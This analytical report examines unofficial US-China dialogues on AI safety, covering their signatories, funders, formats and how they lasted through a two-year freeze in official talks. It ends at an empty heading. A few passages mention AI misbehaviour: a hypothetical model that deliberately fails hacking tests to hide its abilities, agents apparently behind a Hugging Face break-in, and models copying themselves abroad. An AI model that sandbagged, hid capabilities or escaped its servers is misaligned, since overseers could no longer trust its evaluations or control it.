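Few people from Western AI companies have signed. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and an associate professor at New York University, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, signed in Shanghai, and the website lists him as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI and to Scale AI. An adviser has even less power than an employee to commit a company. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the four statements, so most of the big American developers had no one present who might have said how much a proposed test would cost or how long it would take.

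Several signatories used to hold public office. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a justice of California's Supreme Court. Sana Khareghani, who signed at Ditchley Park, once ran the British government's Office for AI. Much of their value to these dialogues comes from their access to ministers, and like Fu Ying, they can also say things that serving officials can't.

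The serving officials who signed come from Singapore, a small state, and from international bodies. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice. Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice. Karine Perset, who signed at Ditchley Park, is the acting head of the division for AI and emerging technologies at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chairs the committee that drafts European standards for AI.

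Singapore's participation probably reflects government policy. According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on testing AI systems for weaknesses, and a small country that trades with both powers has good reason to keep them talking. The Venice meeting fits the usual definition of Track 1.5 better than that of Track 2 because a regulator's executive took part. The same is true of the second day in Beijing, when the scientists met Chinese officials.

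None of the signatories is listed with a job in the United States government, though Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who signed at Ditchley Park, appears to have been a part-time member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board at the time. The board is an independent federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, so his signature would not be evidence of American policy on AI or China. No American official responsible for either subject seems to have signed.

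The Chinese side therefore had closer ties to its government than the American side. The listed Chinese participants include an adviser to the cabinet, a former vice minister and two employees of a ministry think tank. The Americans are professors, charity directors, one company researcher and a few former officials. To learn what happened at a meeting, the Chinese government could ask its own people, while the American government would have to rely on participants outside government who were willing to talk.

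### Who pays, and who has to agree

The disclosed funding comes from American philanthropies. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, is a non-profit registered in the United States, according to its *Our mission*, and IDAIS states that it takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months and specifically for the dialogues. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists two undated grants totalling $1,167,513, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats advanced AI as a potential danger. These grants support the Safe AI Forum's policy work in general, and the forum also does research, advises other non-profits and runs workshops, so only part of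 the money may have gone to the dialogues.

The funding disclosed in these sources totals about $1.6 million, which is probably not all of it. The grant records do not show who paid for the rooms, hotels and dinners in Beijing and Shanghai. If the Chinese hosts paid, state-backed institutions covered part of the cost. That would be normal for a conference, but it would matter to a suspicious member of Congress, just as the grants could matter to a suspicious Chinese official. The Safe AI Forum has so far avoided visibly depending on a funder as controversial as Cyrus Eaton became for Pugwash.

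The forum refuses money from AI companies, which protects it from the charge that it writes rules to suit them. Its funders are still not neutral about AI risk, since Open Philanthropy supports this work because it already takes the danger seriously. People who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to be persuaded by a statement from a group that such a funder supports, even if the funder had no say in the text.

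Chinese hosts need central approval for a meeting in China, according to the Hoover Institution volume. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit without a registered office in China must also work through a Chinese partner, which obtains any approvals and notifies the police in advance. Other rules govern exchanges between scientific institutions, so the law may not have covered the IDAIS meetings.

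The organisers do not mention permits in their accounts of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, but both meetings had Chinese co-hosts and senior officials attended both. Officials would be unlikely to attend an event the authorities had not cleared. The clearance would cover the subject, hosts and guests, but not necessarily the statement, because the scientists in Beijing settled their red lines during the first day of the meeting.

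Beijing can therefore stop a meeting before it happens, without giving a public reason. The Safe AI Forum has also kept up contacts between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the group met in London, Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a joint seminar.

### How some of the participants built CnAISDA

Four of the Chinese signatories, Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, were also the main figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues trace the association's history using documents and dozens of interviews.

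In November 2023 the United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. Some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, but there was no public sign of one until the Beijing academy's annual conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had signed at Ditchley Park, spoke on a panel there, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. In July the party's Central Committee set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety, without saying which risks it meant.

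Several groups then appeared to compete for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared purportedly representing a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

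CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI summit in Paris. The hosts were Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu wrote in a newspaper article introducing the association that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues suggest that the support may have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency.

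The network's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. By approving a network, the government did not have to choose among competing institutions. The government also brought in the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues think this body may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development among people worried about catastrophe.

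At its launch, the association shared a document with six proposals, some of which resemble the IDAIS statements. It called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", as the scientists had in Beijing. It also called on countries to set "early warning thresholds", the term used in Venice five months earlier, for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, so a Chinese official could endorse it without agreeing that any particular test result should trigger a response.

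The association's name also differs by language, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

As of June 2025, CnAISDA could represent China in talks with foreign institutes, advise the government and serve as a first point of contact for foreigners. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Nothing suggested that it could make a Chinese company hand over a model or delay a release.

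The association had a telephone number at Tsinghua. A foreign laboratory with a runaway model could call it and reach people who understood the problem and knew whom to tell in the ministries. They could not give orders to Chinese companies. The association would be most useful for explaining the emergency to people who could, which might save several hours.

The dialogues were only one influence on this. Singer and colleagues also credit the Bletchley summit, a one-sentence warning about extinction that Chinese and Western experts signed in May 2023, and years of earlier work by Chinese scientists. They judge that the government supported the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions of AI, and less out of fear of a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment, whose president signed the Venice statement, published their work, but this judgement is easier to believe because it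 is unflattering to the scientists.

### Speaking for the state, or to it?

The Chinese signatories may be speaking with the state's tacit consent, as the Financial Times suggested after the Beijing meeting, or they may be advocates who want to change their government's mind. Singer and colleagues, who call them "policy entrepreneurs", are closer to the second view.

Much of the evidence fits both official consent and tolerance. Consent would explain why officials came to the meetings and why Yao, Xue and Fu kept signing without any visible damage to their standing, but a government may also tolerate advocates it finds useful or harmless. Cases where the signatories asked for something the state had not accepted are more informative.

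When the scientists called for an international body, China's foreign ministry had already expressed support, in October 2023, for discussing an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations. A Chinese scientist who signs such a call therefore risks little at home. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the ministry's position in a collection of official Chinese statements. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American non-profit that wants strict international limits on AI, so it had reason to look for encouraging statements.

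The Beijing proposal for international auditors and trade penalties went much further than that. Thirteen of its 24 signatories worked in China, and the Chinese government would have been one of the auditors' two main targets. If that government had approved the text line by line, it would probably have wanted the passage softened.

Open models are a better test, because China has many of the leading developers of such models and its companies' interests are therefore clear. In her article on CnAISDA, Fu defended open models and openly disagreed with Bengio, her fellow signatory. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument suited the Chinese companies. In April 2026, however, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London statement, which called for delaying some releases, particularly of open models. If the Chinese signatories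 simply repeated a state position, Fu and Yao should not have ended up so far apart. They may still agree in principle, since one can defend open models in general and want to delay the most dangerous ones.

The way they present their case at home also looks like advocacy. Zhang Hongjiang and Ya-Qin Zhang, for example, suggested safety budgets to Chinese audiences that were smaller than the one-third share they had signed for. People trying to persuade a reluctant government often ask for less than they want. Ya-Qin Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "credible source of references" for policy. He co-founded the project, so this is weak evidence of influence. But he describes the statements as something the Chinese government consults, which would be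 an odd way to describe the government's own views.

A less friendly interpretation is that Beijing is glad to have respected scientists urge restraint on Americans, because the United States has more to lose from slowing down. Xue's appearance with Tegmark at Senator Bernie Sanders's public meeting on existential risk, held on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, could support this interpretation (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The Chinese government would have little reason to object to a scholar telling American politicians that AI is dangerous. But this interpretation doesn't explain why Yao gave the same warning in Shanghai, or why the London signatories asked for limits that would fall heavily on Chinese companies.

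The state most likely permits the activity, and the signatories choose most of the content. How much a signature reveals about the state depends on who signed. A signature from Wei or Fu is fairly good evidence that nobody senior objected, while one from a young Fudan researcher may only show that nobody senior was paying attention. None of these signatures is evidence that China would accept foreign auditors.

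Readers cannot tell from the published texts how much the Chinese participants censor themselves. A scientist who knows that a proposal would anger the leadership will probably not raise it during drafting, and the final statement will not show the omission. Early drafts and candid accounts from attendees would help, but participants have little reason to publish either while they hope to be invited back.

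## University and think-tank exchanges, 2019 to 2026

IDAIS publishes a statement after every meeting. Most other unofficial exchanges on AI between China and the West publish much less, and some publish nothing, so it is hard to count them.

### Eight dialogues, or twelve

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) found eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues focused on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. The count apparently covers series, not individual meetings, since the report describes IDAIS as one dialogue that had met twice, but it does not name the other seven.

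In September 2026 Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cited a newer Concordia AI figure of 12 "Track IIs" in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The figure probably comes from the 2026 edition of the same report, released that July. Kimmel gives it while describing expert talks on AI safety since the governments last met in May 2024, so it could mean 12 dialogues on AI safety in those two years or 12 on AI of any kind since 2022. On the first reading, safety dialogues rose from two to 12, while on the second, AI dialogues grew by only half.

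The table lists the exchanges whose existence and subject are on public record.

| Exchange | Organisers or participants | Known meetings | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | 14 rounds, October 2019 to June 2026 | AI and international security |
| Geneva | Western AI companies, Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions | July and October 2023 | AI safety and standards |
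| IDAIS | Mostly academic scientists | Five, October 2023 to April 2026 | Extreme AI risk |
| Thailand | American and Chinese experts with close government ties | May 2024, as part of a series | AI |
| Digital economy | Former officials, academics and industry experts | Eight rounds to October 2025 | Chips, AI and wireless networks |
| Asia Society | The Asia Society, Chinese government agencies and think tanks | Three rounds, 2023 to August 2026 | Political trust, trade and technology, including AI |

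The first four focus on AI and had begun by May 2024, so they are probably among the eight that Concordia counted. The last two cover AI as one of several subjects, so they probably are not.

AI was a minor topic in unofficial diplomacy at the time. Zhou and colleagues put the number of dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone at 40 or more, so AI accounted for at most a fifth and frontier safety for at most a twentieth. Most people at the AI dialogues were experts in foreign policy and the military, with fewer scientists, company staff or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. A retired general, for example, can explain how an army would react if someone hacked its radar but probably can't judge whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities. Concordia's work includes promoting international cooperation, so it has some interest in finding gaps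 to fill.

Little is known about several of these exchanges. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the experts met in Thailand while American and Chinese officials were holding their own AI dialogue in Geneva. It also reports that the unofficial talks went deeper, but the outlet got its preview from participants. The Asia Society's dialogue is Track 1.5. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) gives only Chinese state television's agenda for the dialogue's third round, held a month before the September 2026 summit.

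### Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running documented series devoted to AI began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao, Sun and colleagues, who belong to the centre's AI project, confirm the date and count 14 rounds by June 2026, roughly one every six months (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026).

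According to the same researchers, each side released project reports, and there were also three reports on AI terminology. It is unclear from their description whether the two institutions agreed on a single glossary or published separate definitions. Either would be useful, because some of the most important words do not translate well. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Zhou and colleagues use "safety" for protection against broad harm from AI accidents or misuse, and "security" for protecting AI systems from attack. If a Chinese delegate proposed joint *anquan* inspections of data centres, an American might expect to check that the models inside could not help make a pathogen, while the Chinese delegate might want to check that nobody could steal the data. They could agree on the proposal and only later discover the misunderstanding.

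Much of the dialogue concerns military uses of AI. After the presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the next question was what human control requires. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests examining weapon systems and conflict scenarios step by step to identify the risks in each. Suppose an AI system classifies radar signals as incoming missiles. An officer still decides whether to fire back, but if she has five minutes and no other source of information, the system's output largely determines her decision. Experts could discuss how much time and independent evidence she needs without revealing how either country's warning system works. Sun also proposes extending the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and says Track 2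 dialogues could start by defining which ones.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warns that loss of control could become a military problem, because governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. She made the point shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Four days passed between the disclosure of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital network, Beijing could have suspected the American government during that time.

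Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's long life to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and says the dialogue can explore new issues before governments have settled their positions. The timing, at least, supports the second claim, since the dialogue started about four years before AI reached the agenda of a meeting between Biden and Xi.

Experts can also simulate a crisis. According to an article in China-US Focus, a commentary website on US-China relations, past exchanges on AI and military security have clarified terms and reviewed case studies, and simulations are especially valuable. The author expects no formal AI treaty soon and thinks talks about practice are more productive than talks about principles. Simulations tend to expose differences that discussions of principles can hide. Two teams may both support "prompt notification" of an AI accident, then find during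 the exercise that one would notify the other within an hour, while the other would first spend a week seeking its leaders' permission.

### Company researchers in Geneva

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings were secret until the Financial Times disclosed them in 2024. TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* reproduces the Financial Times report.

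The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, convened the talks. An unnamed negotiator said that the White House and British and Chinese officials knew about them, though this does not mean that any of the three governments approved of what the participants said. The Chinese embassy in London responded with a general statement supporting cooperation on AI governance.

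Attendees said they had discussed the risks of AI, areas for technical cooperation and ways to encourage investment in safety research. One argued that international standards for AI safety would require agreement among the people in that room, and that others would follow if they agreed. That was optimistic because ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so Western developers were talking to Chinese researchers and not to their Chinese competitors. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. Five months after the second meeting, IDAIS had the opposite gap in Beijing, where the only companies with staff among the signatories were Chinese.

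The participants also said that their policy proposals fed into discussions around the UN Security Council's July 2023 meeting on AI and the Bletchley summit. The Geneva talks also began that July, so the proposals would have had to reach the Security Council discussions quickly.

The organisers planned further talks on aligning AI systems with the laws, norms and values "of each society". This avoids an argument about whose values are right. Two laboratories could work on a method for making a model follow written rules reliably, and each could then write its own rules. Companies in both countries might use the method to stop their models from explaining how to make nerve agents, but a Chinese company might also use it to stop its model from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Western researchers who dislike censorship would have to decide whether the gain in safety justified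 helping with it.

### The digital-economy dialogue and its consensus text

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit that has worked on exchanges with China since the early 1970s, keeps the discussions in its digital economy talks private but publishes what the participants agreed. It held the eighth round with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, a year after the seventh.

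The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is subtitled "Consensus Agreement" but is not binding. Most of it concerns trade, chips and wireless networks. The section on AI covers jobs, education, energy supply, open models and safety, and includes several recommendations on extreme risk.

The delegates wanted both governments to promote "AI safety red lines" at the United Nations and elsewhere, and to invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme AI risks. Because AI agents were developing so quickly, they also asked for a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control, "not subject to bilateral pressures". They did not explain how to protect it from those pressures. The laboratories' staff would need visas, for example, and elsewhere in the text the delegates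 ask the United States to make it easier for Chinese scholars of chips and AI to attend conferences.

Another recommendation was that neither country should carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This would reassure companies and reduce the risk of escalation. The text contains no exception for a data centre where a dangerous model is running out of control, so a government that accepted the rule would presumably have to ask the other side to shut the data centre down.

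The delegates thought that making the two countries' testing methods compatible, or "interoperability", was a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. For example, a Chinese laboratory and an American one might each have its own test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. If both recorded which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had and what counted as success, each could understand the other's results and still set its own pass mark. The delegates also wanted talks on AI safety and security to begin soon, and noted that the two countries use the word "safety" differently.

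The text contains only a few sentences on loss of control, but the makeup of the Chinese delegation makes them more interesting. Its leader chaired the Green Fund, and its members included people from the electronics chamber of commerce, the semiconductor industry association and a school of integrated circuits. Concern about loss of control had evidently spread beyond the computer scientists who sign IDAIS statements. But delegates who disagree about tariffs and chip exports also have a reason to include subjects on which they can agree, and recommending talks commits them to little. The separate AI dialogue they suggested would centre on commercial uses, compatible systems and good business practice.

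### Which subjects do the two countries already agree on?

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 AI policies and corporate governance documents from the United States and China. They were looking for dialogue topics on which the two countries' documents already agree.

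The researchers read the documents in their original languages and noted the risks and preferred approaches to AI governance described in them. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, the need to involve many kinds of organisation in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety. They then excluded subjects that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

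Their recommendations match each subject to the people best placed to discuss it. Governments should discuss national security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Governments and companies should together explore technical standards for reliability, robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and testing by people who deliberately try to make a system fail. Industry groups should include Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance (ways to trace where an image or text came from and whether AI made it). Track 2 dialogues should cover new approaches to safety and governance on which the two sides might agree.

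Under this division, scientists discuss ideas on which governments have not yet had to take a position, and officials discuss subjects that involve secrets. IDAIS does both, since its scientists publicly discuss tests of whether AI can help with weapons. The recommendation on standards fits with the later finding by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues that written protocols are the safest area for cooperation. Standards also came up in the digital-economy dialogue that October, when the delegates asked for compatible testing methods, though there is no sign that they took the idea from the study.

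The method has limits. The same word can have different meanings in different documents, as *anquan* shows, although reading them in the original languages helps. Subjects on which two countries already agree are easier to discuss but not necessarily more important. Two governments might quickly agree that chatbots should be reliable, but make no progress on what to do if a model copies itself abroad. The American part of the comparison also became outdated quickly, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and the study came out.

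### The Singapore Consensus

The exchange with the widest participation took place in Singapore in April 2025, when more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as people from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting produced the first Singapore Consensus, and a second edition followed in 2026.

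The 2025 text divides the research into three areas. Researchers working on assessment try to measure how dangerous a system is, for instance by checking whether a low score on a hacking test reflects low ability. Work on development aims to build systems that do what people intend. Work on control deals with systems after release, and includes monitoring AI agents and being able to stop them. The text describes these areas as layers of defence. If developers miss a dangerous ability during testing, a monitor may still catch the system using it.

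They also look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors would benefit from sharing research. The 2026 edition compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales, but a crash by either makes passengers nervous about flying on both. The comparison works less well for governments, which may want an AI system precisely because it can break into a rival's networks.

The document does not require anyone to do anything, which is one reason so many companies could take part. A laboratory could endorse all of it, spend 1% of its budget on the research it describes, and still release a model that fails every test on the list. The document would matter most if research funders used it to decide what to fund, since a Chinese science agency and an American foundation could then fund parts of the same programme without signing an agreement with each other.

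### What each format allows people to say

If a researcher at a Chinese laboratory discovered that its new model deliberately fails tests of its hacking ability, what she could share would depend on the format. In a closed meeting, she might describe what happened, perhaps without naming the model, and ask whether anyone else had seen it. She could also sign a public statement that some systems deceive their developers, or help write a paragraph on detecting hidden abilities for a research agenda. The closed meeting would give her colleagues the most useful information, but only the statement and the agenda would be available to people who weren't there.

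Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, took part in several closed discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says people can discuss sensitive issues more candidly in such meetings because they don't need to reach a public consensus. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials also used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas for resuming them, then negotiated through official channels, according to Sarah Beran, then the White House's senior official on China. If the Chinese side had rejected an idea, nobody would have had to admit that Washington had proposed it.

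Because the meetings are closed, outsiders have to rely on the participants' word. Most of what is known about the Geneva meetings comes from people who attended or convened them, and they had reason to call the meetings a success. A closed dialogue that achieves nothing can continue for years without outsiders noticing. Scientists from countries that are not taking part also cannot learn from the dialogue or object to what the participants are planning.

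Candour is also risky in itself. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with more offensive power, or accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do. The imaginary researcher runs the second risk, because her story shows the Americans that a Chinese model has hacking abilities worth concealing. A colleague could check a written statement before its release, but she can't take back a remark made over dinner. An earlier guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), covers the risks of such events as well as their benefits. Heide has since helped to run IDAIS.

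Public statements are valuable partly because they expose the signatories to criticism. Anyone can compare what Zhang Hongjiang signed about safety budgets with what he proposed in China, or ask a company whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines how it tests for them. The drawback is vagueness, as with the word "unduly" in the Beijing red lines. Fear of being quoted also keeps people away. OpenAI, which had no signatory on the first four IDAIS statements, sent staff to both Geneva and Singapore.

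The digital-economy dialogue's published text attributes some views to each side but not to named people, which allowed it to record concessions. The American side accepted that Chinese controls on rare earths were affecting the American chip and defence industries. The Chinese side acknowledged that the controls could cost China market share, which a Chinese delegate might have been embarrassed to say under his own name. But readers cannot tell which delegates had doubts, or whether the AI experts among them wrote the passage on loss of control and the others only accepted it.

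Joint research agendas carry the least risk for companies and governments, so they are a poor test of what either would give up. They can still make harder agreements easier to reach. Two countries that want to limit models able to copy themselves will need a reliable test for that ability, and scientists can develop one before their governments agree on the limit. Some people take part in more than one format. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed the Beijing red lines, also helped plan the 2025 Singapore meeting, where they could discuss how to test for abilities such as self-copying with researchers from companies that had signed nothing.

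## Two years without official talks, and what a harder freeze would do

The American and Chinese experts who met in Thailand in May 2024 hoped their governments would soon talk more. That same week, on 14 May, officials from both countries met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The governments held no second round before May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The unofficial meetings continued in the meantime, so they can evidently continue without official talks. It is less clear how they would fare if the governments also stopped people travelling, banned contact or went to war.

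### Geneva, May 2024

About nine officials from each side attended, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior official for technology on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

The meeting produced no agreement, and each government said it had complained about the other. The Americans raised concerns about "misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). In an account translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China in AI. Both governments also called the exchange constructive.

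Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

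Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment blames the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). If an American had asked how China would stop a model that had copied itself to servers abroad, someone who tests models could have answered. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States would have known far more about the chip dispute, and probably had instructions to raise it.

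These accounts come from Americans and may exaggerate the contrast. The Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, which reviews chatbots before their release, so someone on the Chinese side probably knew how China tests models. The two American leaders were policy officials, although Concordia AI notes that the director of the American AI Safety Institute also took part. Who led the Chinese delegation may have mattered more than who else was in it. Geopolitechs points out that the foreign ministry chose its North America department to lead, not its arms control department. That made AI risk one of many disputes in China's relations with the United States.

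MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which is probably an overstatement because neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. However, The Japan Times reported that both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, for two days of talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that they agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI "at an appropriate time". Neither side committed to a date, and the American election was ten weeks away.

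The governments did reach one agreement that year, the presidents' November statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with Moscow to agree to it. At that pace, a second round in late 2024 would probably have achieved little before Biden left office.

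Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested. Julian Gewirtz, formerly the senior official for China on Biden's National Security Council, gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He says Beijing was cool towards the subject at first but came to see little harm in having it on the agenda. In 2025 the reluctance was on the American side, because Vice President Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety.

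Both men worked for Biden and have some reason to blame his successor. China does not seem to have pressed hard for talks either. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, says in the same conversation that he asked people involved in a 2025 government-backed framework on AI safety how Beijing saw misuse and loss of control. They told him that September that both were on the agenda but that they had not yet decided what they thought, and a government that is still undecided has little to propose. Xiao and colleagues report that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI. No AI talks followed that winter.

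By early 2026 some Chinese experts were publicly asking for the talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume. The US government changed its position after April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Concordia AI calls the period a "two year freeze", which fits 2025 better than 2024, since the governments spent part of 2024 negotiating the sentence on nuclear weapons.

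### The unofficial meetings of those two years

The table lists the unofficial meetings on AI that have a public date and place.

| Date | Meeting | Place | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Experts with close government ties | Thailand | Official talks in Geneva the same week |
| 7 August 2024 | China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue, second meeting | Video link | Three weeks before Sullivan met Wang |
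| September 2024 | IDAIS | Venice | Second official round agreed in principle |
| April 2025 | Research priorities meeting | Singapore | Tariffs above 100% on both sides |
| July 2025 | IDAIS | Shanghai | Tariff truce |
| October 2025 | Digital economy dialogue, eighth round | Beijing | Same week as the Busan meeting |
| March 2026 | Safe AI Forum delegation at Yao's college | Beijing | Two months before Trump's visit |
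| April 2026 | IDAIS | London | Ten days after the Mythos announcement |

The list is incomplete. The digital economy dialogue held its seventh round around October 2024, and the Brookings–Tsinghua series probably met about four times in these two years, since it has averaged one round every six months.

The video meeting has had little attention. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body for unofficial diplomacy, organised the Chinese side. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (CPIFA, 2024) lists the institute's president, Wang Chao, as chairman and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, as a member. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, led the Americans. These people could probably contact ministers directly, whereas the American members of IDAIS are mostly professors.

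The unofficial dialogues therefore survived neglect without needing an official dialogue to report to. Participants kept meeting through a change of American president, a tariff war and new Chinese controls on rare earths. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that the dialogues "continued quietly", and the meeting dates support her account.

The detailed record is slightly less encouraging. The first three IDAIS meetings were five and six months apart, but about ten months passed between Venice and Shanghai and nine between Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum's separation from FAR.AI in 2025 may explain the longer gaps as well as politics does. The secret Geneva meetings between Western companies and Chinese institutions have had no publicly known round since October 2023, although the organisers had planned more. Closed dialogues end without an announcement, so a list of those still running overstates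 how well the group as a whole has lasted.

The dialogues may also have become somewhat less useful, even though they continued on schedule. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that good Track 2 talks work through people like him, who can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues still in government. His group met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Many such colleagues leave when an administration changes, and in 2025 their successors were less interested in the subject.

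During these two years, the dialogues faced government neglect, which is milder than active obstruction. Embassies stayed open, flights continued and the presidents met twice. Scientists who wanted to attend mostly needed a visa, an invitation and, on the Chinese side, permission. The period therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if a government deliberately withheld visas or permission.

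### Two American listings and a Chinese warning

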